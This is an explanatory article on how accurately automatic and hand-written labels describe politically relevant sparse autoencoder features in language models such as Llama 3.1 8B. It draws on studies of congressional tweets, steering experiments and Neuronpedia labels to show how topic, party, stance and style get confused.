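# How reliable are automatic labels for political features in language models?

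## What a feature label is and how it is made

A feature label is a short, plain description of the text that makes one small component of a language model's internal activity switch on. A typical label is "References to left-wing political ideologies". Researchers call these components features and find them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The dictionary contains only numbers, so each entry needs a description of what it seems to stand for, and since 2023 a second language model has usually written it. People search, read and act on the labels rather than the numbers, so a mistake in a label carries over into whatever they do next. Political labels are especially easy to get wrong because a party and the subjects its members like to talk about often appear in the same sentences.

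### Why the model's activity needs taking apart

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. A vector can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, sets out the working assumption behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which is that concepts correspond to directions in this space. On this assumption, the further a point lies along the direction for taxation, for example, the more strongly taxation is present in the model's representation of the text.

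Language models seem to represent political party as a direction in their internal activity. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, Tam trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the author's party from the activity there. At layer 18, a single direction separated the parties with a cross-validated AUC of 0.935, which means that a random Republican tweet lies further along the direction than a random Democratic one about 93 times in 100.

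So the model's activity contains information about party. But the probe gives only one number per tweet, and that number could be high because the tweet attacks Joe Biden, because it is about inflation, or because of a habit of phrasing unrelated to policy. To find out which, researchers need to break the model's activity into smaller pieces.

The obvious candidates are the model's neurons, the individual computing units inside each layer, but many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual explanation, superposition. A space with 4,096 axes has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Most concepts are absent from most text, so their directions can overlap slightly and seldom interfere.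 As a result, a single neuron takes part in many concepts, and no short description fits it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the overlapping directions. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed at OpenAI, it does two calculations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

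x̂ = b + Dz

Here x is the model's activity on one token, and b is a constant vector, roughly the average activity over the training text. The encoder, E, is a table of numbers with one row per feature. Multiplying it by x − b gives every feature a raw score. TopK, the sparsity rule, keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. The result is z, the list of feature strengths. A feature fires on a token when its strength there is above zero. The decoder, D, has one column per feature, and that column is the feature's direction. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength, adds up the results, and adds b back to produce x̂, the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂ across a large body of text.

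Older SAEs, including those of Cunningham and colleagues and of Templeton and colleagues, set negative scores to zero and add a penalty to the training error instead of fixing k. The penalty grows with the total strength of the active features, so training pushes most strengths to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer TopK partly because the penalty also weakens features that should stay active.

In a toy example, an activity has two numbers, the dictionary has three features, b is zero and k is one. Feature 1 has the direction (1, 0), feature 2 has (0, 1) and feature 3 has (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same directions as its rows. Some tweet produces the activity x = (1, 2). The raw scores are then 1, 2 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. TopK keeps only the highest score, so z = (0, 0, 2.2), and the decoder returns 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76). The squared error is 0.16; it would have been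 1 if the SAE had kept feature 2 instead.

Suppose the other tweets on which feature 3 fires all attack President Biden. "Criticism of President Biden" is then a sensible label, but it is an inference from those tweets, since the SAE supplied only a direction and a strength of 2.2.

Real dictionaries are much larger. For a second study, *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) trained an SAE with 32,768 features on the congressional tweets at layer 18, and 64 of those features fire on each input. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and Gao and colleagues trained one of 16 million on GPT-4. Some of these features never need a label, since about 65 percent of those in the 34-million dictionary did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens.

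Labels also cover only part of the activity, because whatever the reconstruction misses has no feature to label. The constant b has no label either, and it can matter politically. Tam gave 84 prompts to the version of Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions and measured how far its activity lay along the partisan direction. The average was 0.169, on the Republican side, although the model's answers were balanced. The constant accounted for 0.114 of this, because that is where the average congressional tweet lies. The features together added 0.041 and the reconstruction error 0.013. Two thirds of the apparent lean therefore came from the text on which Tam had trained the SAE, and no feature label could have explained it.

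### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature automatically, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect activating examples, the passages on which the feature fires. A language model called the explainer reads some of these passages and writes a label. A language model called the scorer then uses only the label to predict where the feature fires in other passages. The label scores well if the predictions match the feature's actual strengths. This procedure has many variations. In the basic recipe in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), the explainer also sees passages on which the feature is weak and has to name what the strong ones share.

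The method was applied to neurons before it was applied to SAE features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, an earlier and much smaller model. OpenAI released a description and a score for every neuron, and called the descriptions imperfect. Later that year, Cunningham and colleagues applied the same procedure to SAE features and found that they scored better on average than neurons, although the advantage faded in later layers.

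Many labels were still bad, even though they were better on average. Cunningham and colleagues printed the results for the first five features of one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary. They scored each label on a scale where 1 would mean that predicted and real strengths rise and fall together exactly. "Legal terms and court case references" looks like a good label but scored 0.19, while a label about the letter W scored 0.55. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so the strengths predicted from it tended slightly to fall when the real ones rose. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident neuron descriptions. None of these were political features, but there is no obvious reason why political ones should be easier to label.

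People can label a handful of features by hand, as Tam did, but labelling a whole dictionary this way would take too long. Tam ranked all 32,768 features by how much each helped to tell the parties apart, then read the thirty tweets on which each of the top-ranked features fired most strongly. Five had recognisable political content, including one for anti-Biden attack rhetoric and one for progressive legislative advocacy. Reading thirty tweets for every feature would mean reading 983,040 tweets. At ten seconds each, that would take one reader about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work, with no second reader to check the labels. A dictionary of 16,000 features would take about half as long, and one of 300,000 would take more than a decade.

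By contrast, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimates that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features costs $1,300 with Llama 3.1 as the explainer, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier automatic methods would have cost around $200,000. At the Llama rate, labelling Tam's whole dictionary would cost less than $30. EleutherAI also reports that the models' labels resemble human labels. This is some reassurance, but a person who reads only the strongest examples can be misled by them just as a model can.

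### What people do with political labels

Most users start by searching a list of labels for a term such as "immigration" or "gun control". A wrong label can waste their time by returning a feature that is about something else, or it can hide a relevant feature without anyone noticing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a non-political example of a label that hides a feature. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model toward writing "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, but its automatic description does not mention John. A search for a politician can fail for the same reason, or because the model represents the politician with several features.

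Some users want to steer with a feature, which means adding its direction to the model's activity while the model writes. Tam added the anti-Biden feature to the base model, the version without alignment training, and prompted it about diversity programs in the federal government. Its output called them a joke. If the label is wrong, an experimenter steers the model toward something unintended, or sees no effect and mistakenly concludes that the method doesn't work. The second mistake may have been common. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) labelled features that had shown little steering power in an earlier benchmark, using datasets whose texts already had concept labels instead of asking a language model. Steering became substantially stronger, though still weaker than a plain written instruction, so the earlier weakness apparently came partly from the labels.

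Wrong labels matter more when an auditor screens a model for political bias, because the labels go straight into the finding. The auditor runs prompts through the model, notes which features activate, and reads their labels. For example, of the twenty tweets that most strongly activated Tam's feature 32143, 18 were by Republicans and 2 by Democrats. The feature was also the largest contributor to the instruction-trained model's partisan score on 83 of the 84 prompts. An auditor who had labelled it "Republican messaging" would have reported that the model leans right on nearly everything. When Tam read the tweets, they ranged from Afghanistan to fentanyl to civil rights, but they shared a format of numbered points, cited statistics, and the tone of an official inquiry. The instruction-trained model also writes this way, and Republicans in this set of tweets happened to do so more often than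 Democrats.

Even a label that fits the strongest examples can mislead an auditor. Another of Tam's features fired most strongly on social-justice advocacy about abortion and guns, and 28 of its top 30 tweets read as Democratic. In the base model it also fired, more weakly, on prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. Those weaker activations are poor evidence that the model holds progressive views on these topics. Templeton and colleagues caution more generally, when discussing features for concepts such as bias and deception, that a model can represent something without acting on it.

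Finally, some researchers use the features to describe political text rather than to study the model. Peng and colleagues list labels from an SAE trained on congressional speeches, including "tax cuts or benefits for the wealthy" and "criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". Researchers can then find which features predict the speaker's party and treat the result as a hypothesis about how the parties talk. In this use, a wrong label leads to a wrong claim about Congress. For example, one passage under the "inaction" label is the old saying that evil triumphs when good men do nothing. Whether it criticizes Congress depends on the rest of the speech, but a researcher who trusts the label and counts how often the feature fires will count it as criticism.

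### Where SAEs and their rivals stand in late 2026

Enthusiasm for SAEs has cooled since 2024, though the case against them is fairly narrow. In large tests they did worse than simple methods at detecting a concept chosen in advance or steering toward it, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority, as Peng and colleagues recount. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a related move at Anthropic on December 3, away from fully reverse-engineering models and toward present-day safety work. Peng and colleagues reply that SAEs are still good at finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, and Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found many features of small dictionaries again in every larger one, up to 131,072 entries. Interest in neurons has also returned. Cammarata, who first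 had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain them, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report descriptions that predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron fires, at least when the comparison is random text. But neurons need labels as much as SAE features do, so switching to them does not solve the labelling problem. Another approach describes the model's activity directly in words, without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to turn a vector into a paragraph and another to turn the paragraph back into the vector. The paragraphs often get the theme right and the specifics wrong, for example by naming a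 king whom the text never mentions. More worryingly, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that such a system, when started from deliberately implausible descriptions, reconstructed the activity almost as well as a normal one while 99.3 percent of its statements remained implausible.

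## Deciding what a political label claims: topic, party, stance or style

Suppose an explainer reads thirty tweets and labels a feature "Republican criticism of immigration policy". The label contains three claims: the tweets are about immigration, Republicans wrote them, and they take a critical position. The position is unclear, since a Democrat who attacked the Trump administration for separating families at the border was also criticising immigration policy. People who use the label may also assume that the tweets share a style and that the feature makes the model write such criticism, though neither claim is in the label.

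A feature can satisfy any one of these claims and fail the rest, so each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example of a label | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | "Mentions of immigration" | The feature fires on the subject whichever side is speaking, and stays silent on other subjects |
| Party | "Tweets by Republicans" | The recorded party of the authors, compared with each party's share of the whole corpus |
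| Stance | "Support for stricter border controls" | The feature fires on one side of an argument and not on the other side of the same argument |
| Register (style and format) | "Numbered points with cited statistics" | The feature fires on the same style in unrelated subjects, and stops when the content stays and the style changes |
| Effect on output | "Makes the model argue for border controls" | Text that the model writes with and without the feature's direction, from the same prompts |

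Topic and stance are easy to confuse because some parties talk about certain topics more than others do. Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026), in *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, trained classifiers to predict a speaker's party. An early version, which used only the words a speech contained, attributed a Social Democrat's speeches that mentioned "immigration" to right-wing parties, even when the speeches favoured immigration. It had learned who talks about immigration but not what they say about it. A feature can have the same fault, and an explainer given only its strongest examples would probably label it anti-immigration.

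Party is different because it is a fact about the author and may not show in the text. A later classifier, which read words in context, misclassified the Social Democrat Ulrike Simma. Sulollari and colleagues attribute the error to her past, since she had stood for the Greens in 1996 before joining the Social Democrats for the 1999 election. The classifier's label may well have described how she spoke, even though the parliamentary record listed her party correctly.

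The most useful evidence for a stance label is a pair of texts that differ in little besides stance. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 such pairs, called TwinViews-13k. In one pair, the left-leaning statement wants the law to require paid family leave and the right-leaning one wants employers to decide. A feature that fires equally on both is about family leave. If it fires on only one, it responds to something besides the topic, which could be style rather than stance. Fulay and colleagues told the model to keep the two statements similar in style and length, but they can't rule out a systematic difference. When they looked for statements that seemed to be assigned to the wrong side, most were assigned correctly but written in the other side's style. One argued for school choice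 in terms of parents' "values and preferences", which they considered more typical of the left.

A stance label should also name the issue. "Left-wing" can cover views on taxes, abortion and foreign policy that don't always go together. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a direction trained on a single left–right axis can mix several concepts, and reports that directions trained on separate dimensions generalised better to new data. A label such as "supports mandatory paid leave" is therefore safer and easier to check than "progressive".

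Activating examples show only what the model reads, so they can't establish that a feature affects output. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) measures what a model writes by having it answer political questions and using GPT-4o-mini to score each answer −1 for left-leaning or 1 for right-leaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) show that the training objective of an SAE follows from a model of text as a mixture of topics, and conclude that features are components of a theme rather than directions for steering. If they are right, a feature is most likely to support a claim about topic, rather than one about party, stance or style.

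### What Tam's party splits measure

Wendy Tam's two papers of June 2026 show how these claims get mixed up. Their 190,491 tweets were written by sitting members of Congress between September 2016 and February 2023, and each is labeled only with its author's party. Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus" therefore counts as a Republican tweet. Tam chose layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B because the partisan direction is stable by then and enough layers remain for an intervention to affect the output. The SAE, which has 64 of its 32,768 features active at a time, loses a little of the information about party. A classifier that uses only the feature strengths reaches an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for one that uses the full activity.

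Tam also used that classifier's ranking to pick which features to read. A feature's party split is the number of its thirty strongest tweets that come from each side. Feature 32143 came from a separate search for what was driving the model's partisan score, and its split covers twenty tweets.

| Feature | Tam's description | Party split |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Anti-Biden attack rhetoric | 30 Republican, 0 Democratic |
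| 27699 | Republican opposition framing | 30 Republican, 0 Democratic |
| 27872 | Crime and inflation | 29 Republican, 1 Democratic |
| 19268 | Progressive legislative advocacy | 0 Republican, 30 Democratic |
| 12677 | Social justice advocacy on abortion and guns | 2 Republican, 28 Democratic |
| 7612 | High-conflict rhetoric from both parties | 16 to 14 |
| 32143 | Formal, itemised discourse | 18 Republican, 2 Democratic |

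Tam wrote all these labels by hand and calls the reading "interpretive rather than automated". They don't show how accurate automatic labels are, but they are useful for comparison, because Tam is a political scientist and could see every author's party. The wording does change between papers, though. Feature 19268 is labelled as voting rights and democracy in *The Amplifying Mirror* and as progressive legislation in *The Neutral Mask*. The descriptions of the splits change too. The earlier paper describes the one-sided features as firing almost exclusively on tweets from a single party, which is a fact about the authors. The later one describes tweets "in the Republican direction" or "reading Democratic in nature", which could mean the author's party, the tweet's position on the partisan axis, or Tam's own impression.

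A one-sided split is also less surprising than it looks, because the ranking favoured features that help to predict party. Feature 7612 is the exception, as it had one of the ten largest weights but its top tweets divide almost evenly between the parties. Tam attributes its high rank to how much its strength varies, not to a consistent lean. An explainer might reasonably label this feature "partisan rhetoric", which would be correct only if "partisan" means combative rather than typical of one party.

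### A format that looks Republican

Feature 32143 shows how far a party split can mislead. If both parties had written equal numbers of tweets and the feature were unrelated to party, a split of 18 to 2 or more in the Republicans' favour would occur about twice in 10,000 tries, so the association with Republicans is probably real. Anyone using the split alone would label the feature Republican, while a reader of two or three of the tweets might choose border security or the withdrawal from Afghanistan.

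Neither description fits all the tweets that Tam read, which also deal with Hamas, election reform and Chinese military spending. The tweets share only an itemised, investigative format, and this consistency across topics is good evidence for a claim about style.

The feature also fires when the instruction-trained model reads ordinary prompts. Its strength ranged from 0.9 to 1.6 across Tam's 84 prompts, with a mean of 1.2. Its direction overlaps slightly (0.027) with the partisan direction, so it adds about 1.2 × 0.027 = 0.03 to the partisan score of a typical prompt. Tam's explanation is that alignment training taught the model to answer in the same formal, structured style.

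That explanation is plausible, though the tweets don't prove it. A stricter test would be to rewrite a Democratic tweet about abortion as numbered points with cited statistics and see whether feature 32143 starts to fire. If the explanation is right, rewriting one of the eighteen Republican tweets as a casual remark should stop the feature from firing.

### A label that fits only the strongest examples

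Feature 12677 has the opposite problem. The tweets that activate it most strongly have a recognisable subject and side, and "social justice advocacy on abortion and guns" describes them well. But a topic label should hold wherever the feature fires, and this one fails because the feature also fires in the base model on everyday subjects such as breakfast and car buying.

The SAE may be part of the cause. It selects 64 features for every input, whatever its topic. Because it learned its dictionary from congressional tweets, it has to represent a sentence about breakfast with features that were useful for describing Congress, and some poor matches seem unavoidable. A mismatch between models may also contribute. *The Amplifying Mirror* trained its SAE on the instruction-trained version of Llama, and *The Neutral Mask* presumably uses the same dictionary, since the same feature numbers recur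 there. The stray activations occur only when the SAE is applied to the base model. In the instruction-trained model, feature 12677 and the other four features with recognisable political content did not activate on any of the 84 prompts.

Whatever the cause, the label needs to be narrower. The thirty tweets can support "Social justice advocacy on abortion and guns, at high strength", but not the label without those qualifiers.

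### How a corpus of legislators defines what is partisan

The partisan direction that Tam uses is whatever best separates Republican from Democratic tweets in this corpus, and the numbers it gives depend on that corpus. A text's score is its position along the direction, and Tam splits the score into three parts:

score = b·w + (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …)·w + e·w

Here w is the partisan direction, b is the SAE's constant, each z is a feature's strength, each d is that feature's direction, and e is the reconstruction error. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

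The instruction-trained model's average score of 0.169 is about twice the average for Republican tweets, 0.080. The constant, which is the same for every prompt, contributed 0.114 of it, or 68 percent. The features contributed a net 0.041, because those pointing toward the Republicans (0.232 in all) and those pointing toward the Democrats (−0.191) nearly cancelled. Tam attributes 79.4 percent of that 0.041 to feature 32143. This percentage is high because the net contribution is small; the feature makes up about 14 percent of the Republican total.

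It is less clear what the constant represents. Tam interprets it as the position of congressional tweets on the axis, but adds that the calculation can't show whether policy, register or the party make-up of Congress put it there. The constant is 0.114, but the average of all tweets must lie between the Democratic average of −0.086 and the Republican average of 0.080. Training may have moved the constant away from the overall average, or the two sets of scores may be on different scales. In either case, zero on this axis isn't political neutrality, and a positive score alone doesn't justify calling a text or a feature right-wing.

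The corpus also makes it hard to separate party from being in or out of power. Republicans were in opposition to President Biden for the last two years it covers, and an opposition tends to question and investigate. The itemised, investigative format of feature 32143 may therefore reflect being in opposition as much as being Republican. If so, Democratic tweets from the Trump years should often share that format, and the dates and authors of the activating tweets would show whether they do. A simpler check for feature 27699, "Republican opposition framing", is whether it ever fires on Democratic attacks on Trump.

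Researchers who study other parliaments routinely separate these things. *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament* (2024) covers 29 national and regional parliaments and labels speeches separately for left–right orientation and for whether the speaker's party is in government. Sulollari and colleagues found that Austrian parties that govern together come to sound more alike, while opposition parties move away from them. An SAE trained on Austrian speeches from a single coalition could easily produce a "conservative" feature that actually reflects being in government.

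### Whether policy and register are separate kinds of feature

Tam separates policy features, which carry recognisable political content, from register features, which carry a manner of speaking. The policy features include 9036 and 19268. The three register features are 32143, 9202 ("institutional voice") and 25717 ("energy/taxes/spending style"). Tam uses this distinction to argue that the instruction-trained model scores slightly Republican because of its register and not because of any policy view.

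The feature descriptions don't fit neatly into policy and register. Feature 25717 counts as register, although its description covers energy, taxes and spending, which are policy topics. Attacking President Biden is a stance toward a person, but the feature with that description, 9036, counts as policy. Tam concedes that the five political features were only the closest thing to policy in the dictionary.

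The numbers from the steering experiment don't support the distinction. Tam steered with each feature at several strengths and measured the change in partisan score. At the highest strength, 9036 moved the score by 1.46 toward the Republicans, and the register feature 25717 moved it by 1.29, or 88 percent as much. On the Democratic side, 19268 moved it by 1.28 and the register feature 9202 by 1.16. Only the third register feature, 32143, had a much smaller effect, at 0.44. If register features had no political content, one might expect all three to have effects as small as 32143's.

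But these shifts can't settle the question, because they don't depend on what the model writes. Adding a direction changes the score by the strength times the direction's overlap with the partisan axis. That is why Tam reports identical shifts for the base and instruction-trained models, even though their outputs differ completely. A register feature can point strongly toward one party simply because that party's members favour the register.

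The models' output is better evidence, and it supports some labels more than others. Without steering, the base model wrote that federal diversity programs were "not only a good idea" but the law. With feature 9036 added, it wrote that they were a joke. The stance reversed, but the printed passage doesn't mention Biden, so "anti-Biden rhetoric" may be too narrow a label for the feature's effect on output. The evidence for the label on feature 19268 is weaker. With it added, the base model wrote that the diversity programs were a moral imperative and produced a defence of access to abortion, but its unsteered text took the same side on both. The instruction-trained model's text stayed balanced throughout, so a claim about a feature's effect on output has to name the model.

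Tam also steered with the register features on the same 12 prompts, but the printed examples all come from 9036 and 19268, so the comparison that would test the distinction is missing. If 25717 represents style, adding it to the base model should change how the model writes about diversity programs without changing its position. The register label is well supported for 32143, whose tweets share a format, but remains doubtful for 25717 until someone shows this effect. A feature can also belong to both types. If it responds both to Republican arguments about energy and to the phrasing Republicans usually use for them, its label should mention both.

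### Automatic labels that name a topic and no side

Tam's labels are at least meant to state a political side. Most of the automatic labels that *SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports for political features don't state one, even though the method picked those features because they separate left from right.

The selection used the TwinViews pairs. For every feature, He and colleagues compared how much its average strength differs between left-leaning and right-leaning statements with how much it varies within each group. They kept the 128 features with the highest ratios, narrowed them further with 50 linear classifiers, and trained a weighted combination to steer a model from left to right. A positive weight means that the combination adds the feature when pushing the model rightward, and a negative weight means that it subtracts it. The labels come from Neuronpedia, a public website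 for browsing features. These are the ten features with the largest weights for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Feature | Automatic label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5567 | References to colonization and its impact on cultures and societies | −3.91 |
| 26190 | Issues and critiques related to exercise and fitness | −1.73 |
| 26472 | References to political clashes and ideological debates within the Democratic Party | 1.10 |
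| 814 | Topics related to political commentary and criticism, esp. on women's rights | 1.06 |
| 28139 | Elements related to societal issues and debates around equality and rights | 0.81 |
| 29767 | Punctuation marks and their contexts in sentences | −0.69 |
| 25881 | Themes related to structure and flexibility in organizations | −0.68 |
| 30653 | References to political ideologies and their implications in legislation | −0.64 |
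| 13929 | Phrases on empowerment and control over personal/educational choices | −0.54 |
| 17413 | References to political opposition and anti-group sentiments | −0.49 |

None of the ten labels states a position on an issue. One names a party, but only as the subject of a debate. Its weight is on the right-wing side. A search of these labels for "conservative" or "left-wing" would find nothing.

The list for another model, Gemma-2-9B, is similar. Its largest weight by far, −22.32, belongs to "Phrases related to historical injustices and racial narratives". The label that comes closest to naming a side is "Terms related to capitalism and its critiques". The three features with positive weights have labels about medical research, essential characteristics and medical disclosure laws, none of which sounds right-wing. "Concepts related to freedom and individual liberty" might sound right-wing,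 at least to an American reader, but its weight is negative. A label's subject matter is also a poor guide to the task. The list for truthfulness, where the task was to move Gemma from true statements to false ones, includes "Discussions around political strategies and party dynamics", which looks as if it belongs with the political features.

The topic labels may still be accurate. The statements in a TwinViews pair share a broad topic, but the two sides raise different issues within it. In a pair on police reform, the left-leaning statement mentions systemic racism and the right-leaning one mentions law and order. A feature that detects talk of racism would separate the two sides very well, and labeling it only "racism" would be accurate but would omit why the feature was selected. The fitness and punctuation labels are harder to explain this way. They may be mistaken, or the features may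 respond to small differences in how GPT-3.5 Turbo phrased the two sides.

The weights alone can't establish what a feature's label should claim, because training set them jointly and each one depends on which other features are in the combination. The full combination made 60.5 percent of Llama's outputs right-leaning, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, but that result doesn't test any single label. It would be more informative to run the TwinViews pairs through Llama and count how often the left-leaning statement activates feature 5567 more strongly than the right-leaning one. If it usually did, the label could read "colonization and its effects, mostly in left-leaning statements".

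## Writing the label: which examples the explainer sees

An explainer can describe only the passages it receives. If all of them attack President Biden, neither a model nor a person can tell from them whether the feature would also fire on an attack on President Trump. Whoever sets up the labelling determines what the explainer can learn about the feature by choosing the corpus, the passages and the wording of the prompt.

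Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tested most of these choices one at a time. They usually gave Llama 3.1 70B forty passages of 32 tokens each. They labelled more than 500 features of Google's Gemma 2 9B and scored the labels by fuzzing and detection, two tests of whether a label predicts where a feature fires. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both. They didn't pick the features for political content, so applying their results to political labels is partly inference.

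| Choice | Setting | Median fuzzing | Median detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which passages | Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| | Random | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Equal numbers from each band of strength | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| How many | 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| | 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| | 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Token strengths | Shown | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Not shown | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Who writes the label | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
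| | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| | A person | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Apart from the weak results of the smallest explainer, the differences are slight. Fuzzing scores vary much more from feature to feature, with the middle half running from 0.67 to 0.86 under the usual recipe. But a choice that barely changes the median score can still completely change the label for a particular feature.

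### Choosing the passages

A feature can get a label only if it fires somewhere in the corpus. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of general web text through the model, 15 percent of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 never fired. With a corpus closer to the SAE's training text, only 1 percent never fired. The features that did fire got labels of about the same quality from either corpus.

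A general corpus may therefore contain too little political text to label the rarer political features. A corpus like Tam's congressional tweets contains plenty, but it doesn't show what a feature does elsewhere, such as feature 12677's activity on text that mentions breakfast. The period a corpus covers also matters. If it starts in 2021, a feature for attacks on the sitting president will look like a feature for attacks on Biden.

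An explainer given more examples is more likely to see passages from both parties. If one in ten of a feature's activating passages comes from the other party, a random sample of ten will include none of them 35 percent of the time, and a sample of forty only 1.5 percent of the time. More examples also make the prompt longer, and Paulo and colleagues found no further gain above forty.

Extra examples help much less if they all come from the top of the ranking. The strongest passages usually show the clearest pattern, but they can make the label too narrow. For one feature, the strongest passages led the explainer to "the concept of a buffer". A random sample showed that the feature also fired on "buff" and on Buffy, the television character. The wider label raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. A political feature's label can be too narrow in the same way if one politician dominates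 the feature's strongest passages.

Random sampling can instead produce labels that are too broad. A second feature fired most strongly on descriptions of food, often leftovers. Given a random sample, the explainer wrote a label about prepositions, articles and words for quantity, which scored 0.54 on detection, compared with 0.89 for the food label. A political feature could similarly be labeled "political text", which is hard to refute and of little use. It makes sense to write one label from the passages that activate the feature most strongly and another from a sample across all strengths. If the two differ, the label should include the strength at which it holds, as with feature 12677.

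### Marks, contrasts and the prompt

Paulo and colleagues mark the tokens on which the feature fires and list the activation strengths after each passage. The marks help the explainer distinguish a feature for Biden's name from one for the criticism around it. They can also mislead the explainer, because a feature that responds to a whole attack may fire only on the word "Biden", and the explainer may then mention only the name in its label.

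The length of the passages matters for stance too. A 32-token passage holds roughly two dozen words, and a speaker can quote an opponent for longer than that before rejecting the view. Changing the length slightly made little difference to the scores, but Paulo and colleagues expect their method to do poorly at describing features that depend on long stretches of text. Longer passages would mean fewer examples or a more expensive explainer.

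Their explainer sees no passages where the feature is inactive. Peng and colleagues' recipe includes weakly activating passages, and for a stance label the best of these are hard negatives, such as passages in which the other party argues the same issue. But if every activating passage is Republican and every contrast is Democratic, the explainer will find a partisan difference even when the feature responds to numbered lists, so the contrasts should include inactive passages from both parties.

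The wording of the prompt can also lead the explainer to leave one political side out of the label. Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer to be concise, not to list several possible interpretations, and to ignore uninformative examples. These instructions are reasonable for most features, but on a political feature, an explainer that has read 35 Republican passages and 5 Democratic ones could treat the 5 as uninformative. The instructions also rule out a label like "attacks on either party's leader, or possibly just the itemised format". Asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't raise the scores. Asking separately about topic, party, stance and style, and allowing "can't tell" as an answer, would be a more promising change, but nobody seems to have tested it on political features.

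Paulo and colleagues think shorter labels are generally more useful, although their scores don't account for length. Short labels are easier to search, but they can leave out necessary detail. For example, "immigration" omits the political side and the strength at which the label applies, both of which are stated in "calls for stricter border controls, at high strength".

### Pairs of labels for the same feature

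Neuronpedia shows how much a label can depend on the explainer. For many features of GPT-2 Small, it gives two labels written with the same method, one by GPT-3.5 Turbo and one by GPT-4o mini. It also lists the tokens each feature promotes, which are those its direction makes the model more likely to write next. In the table, 3-res-jb/1913 means feature 1913 of the SAE that takes the activity entering layer 3 as input.

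| Feature | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Among the most promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-res-jb/1913 | "the two major parties in the US" | "political party affiliations and voting behavior" | senators, lawmakers, Legislature |
| 2-res-jb/2773 | Political parties, particularly the Republican party | Political parties, "particularly Republicans and Democrats" | majorities, orthodoxy, moderates |
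| 0-res-jb/1141 | "Donald Trump" | The name "Donald" in various contexts | Donald, Trump, Hillary, Barack |
| 11-res-jb/8941 | Names of political figures and comments about them | Political statements and endorsements | Democrats, Republicans, Gorsuch, Romney |
| 7-res-jb/1305 | "left-wing political affiliations" | "left-wing political ideologies and their associated terminology" | hander, wing, flank, brain |
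| 9-res-jb/8962 | "political partisanship" | "partisanship" | affiliation, bias, animosity |

The promoted tokens are only a partial check because they relate to what the model writes next, not to what makes the feature fire. For feature 1913, they fit the first label better: "senators" and "lawmakers" often follow "Republican" or "Democratic", and none of the listed tokens is about how people vote. The second label also isn't restricted to the United States. A passage about British voters would therefore help test the labels, since the feature should fire on it under the second label but not the first.

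The two labels for feature 2773 differ on party, which matters more to an auditor. A search for Republican features would return this one under either label, but only the first label suggests a partisan lean. The promoted tokens fit both parties' names equally well, but swapping "Republican" for "Democratic" in the activating passages would show which label is right.

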